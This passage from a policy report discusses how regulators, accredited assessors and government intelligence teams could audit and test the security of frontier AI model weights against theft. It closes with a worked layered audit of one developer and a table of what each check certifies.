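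Hurel and colleagues did not consider government regulators, and a weight-security assessor would create a different mix of risks. Assessors rarely need to open a weight file, so the risk of direct theft is lower. They need accounts, network diagrams and lists of unfixed faults, so stolen login details, accidental exposure and leftover access matter more. CISA's testers broke into one organisation through a tool that earlier assessors had left behind.

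Hurel and colleagues recommend giving each evaluator only the access the task requires, for a limited time. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors examine different parts of the company. Splitting the work limits what one corrupt auditor can reveal, but it also makes it harder to notice small weaknesses that an attacker could combine to reach the weights. Someone therefore has to see all the findings, and a foreign intelligence agency would gain the most from recruiting that person.

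The assessor's report creates the same conflict between secrecy and scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the full report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Under SAFE-AI, the regulator would publish common weaknesses without naming companies. That works for hospitals because there are thousands of them, but if the regulator reported that two of five developers lacked a safeguard, a thief would have a 40% chance of picking a vulnerable one at random. SAFE-AI would also name developers that fail to comply, so the regulator would have to word its notices carefully to avoid revealing a fault before the developer had repaired it.

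The timing of a public notice can also give information away. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that certificates lapse when an important assumption stops being true. If a certificate publicly lapsed on the day a developer moved its weights to a new storage system, attackers would learn that its defences were changing. The regulator could receive the notice immediately and the public later.

### What a government would have to do itself

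Commercial testers cannot lawfully copy everything an intelligence agency does, so Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter. They would use zero-days, break into buildings, deceive staff and start some tests with an insider's login details. Developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. These tests would be much stronger than a commercial firm's and the only ones to come close to an OC4 or OC5 operation.

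The agencies would have reason to hold back because a zero-day used in a test may lose its value for spying. Companies may also hesitate to let spies study their networks, and a Chinese or European developer would almost certainly refuse an American team. A European government could ask its own intelligence services to run the test.

Nevo also wants the government to build facilities that companies cannot build themselves. He proposes small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch, followed by full-scale SL5 data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and partnerships with private companies would run them, as with the Energy Department's national laboratories. Until such a facility exists, a frontier developer would predictably fail an SL5 test, though the details of the failure would still be useful.

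### A layered audit of one developer

Most of these proposals can work together. Suppose a developer sells one model and is training a stronger one. It stores weights at two of its own sites and a third rented from a cloud company. A regulator wants to know whether criminals or insiders could steal either model, so it orders three checks. Each check covers both models, all three sites, and every supplier whose staff can access the weights.

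An accredited assessor starts with the common baseline, here NIST's High list. NIST's planned AI overlays would also build on an existing baseline, though NIST has asked for other ways to decide which controls to assume. The assessor finds that 12 administrators at the rented site log in with only a password. The developer adds a second factor, and the assessor tests the change.

A specialist team then checks the controls specific to weights, using RAND's SL3 list. The developer's register lists 14 copies of the two models, but the team searches the storage systems and finds 16. The extra copies are a checkpoint on a research server and an automatic backup at the cloud company. The team also finds that a single engineer can raise the limit on outgoing data. The developer deletes the two extra copies and makes the system require a second person's approval for any change to the limit.

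The attack testers go last. They have 12 weeks and an ordinary researcher's account to try to reach a dummy weight file, and they may not touch the real weights. In week five they reach the dummy file through a program that builds the company's software, because the program holds passwords for both the research and training networks. Neither earlier check had looked at the program as a link between the networks. The developer separates the passwords, and the testers find no other route in the remaining seven weeks.

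| Check | What it would certify | What it would not certify |
|---|---|---|
| Common baseline | The listed controls existed, and worked in the samples, on the dates of the check | That no forgotten copy of the weights exists, or that the controls suit weights at all |
| Weight-specific controls | Every copy found in the searched systems is on the register, and one person alone cannot approve access or change the data limit | That no copy exists on a disk in a drawer, that the software has no unknown flaw, or that two employees will not conspire |
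| Attack test | This team, with these methods and this account, found no second route in seven weeks | That no route exists, or that a richer and more patient attacker would fail |

Doing the baseline check first saves money, because testers who arrive before it may spend weeks on missing updates and weak passwords. Each layer can also improve the others. For example, if testers find shared passwords at one developer, the regulator could add them to next year's list and have the other developers check for the same fault, without naming the developer where it was found.

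The certificate would state the conditions under which it applies. A new cloud supplier or storage system would trigger a fresh check of the weight-specific controls, since either could create copies that the team never saw. The certificate would cover only the weights, not research know-how, which is harder to contain because, as RAND points out, it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

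With those limits, the audit would be good evidence that an ordinary criminal gang would struggle to steal either model. It would be fair evidence about whether a lone dishonest employee could steal one, though the testers tried only one kind of account, and little evidence about whether an intelligence agency could. To assess that threat, the regulator would need the stricter requirements that Thiergart and colleagues drafted for SL5, assessors with security clearances, and a government team willing to use its best methods against the developer.
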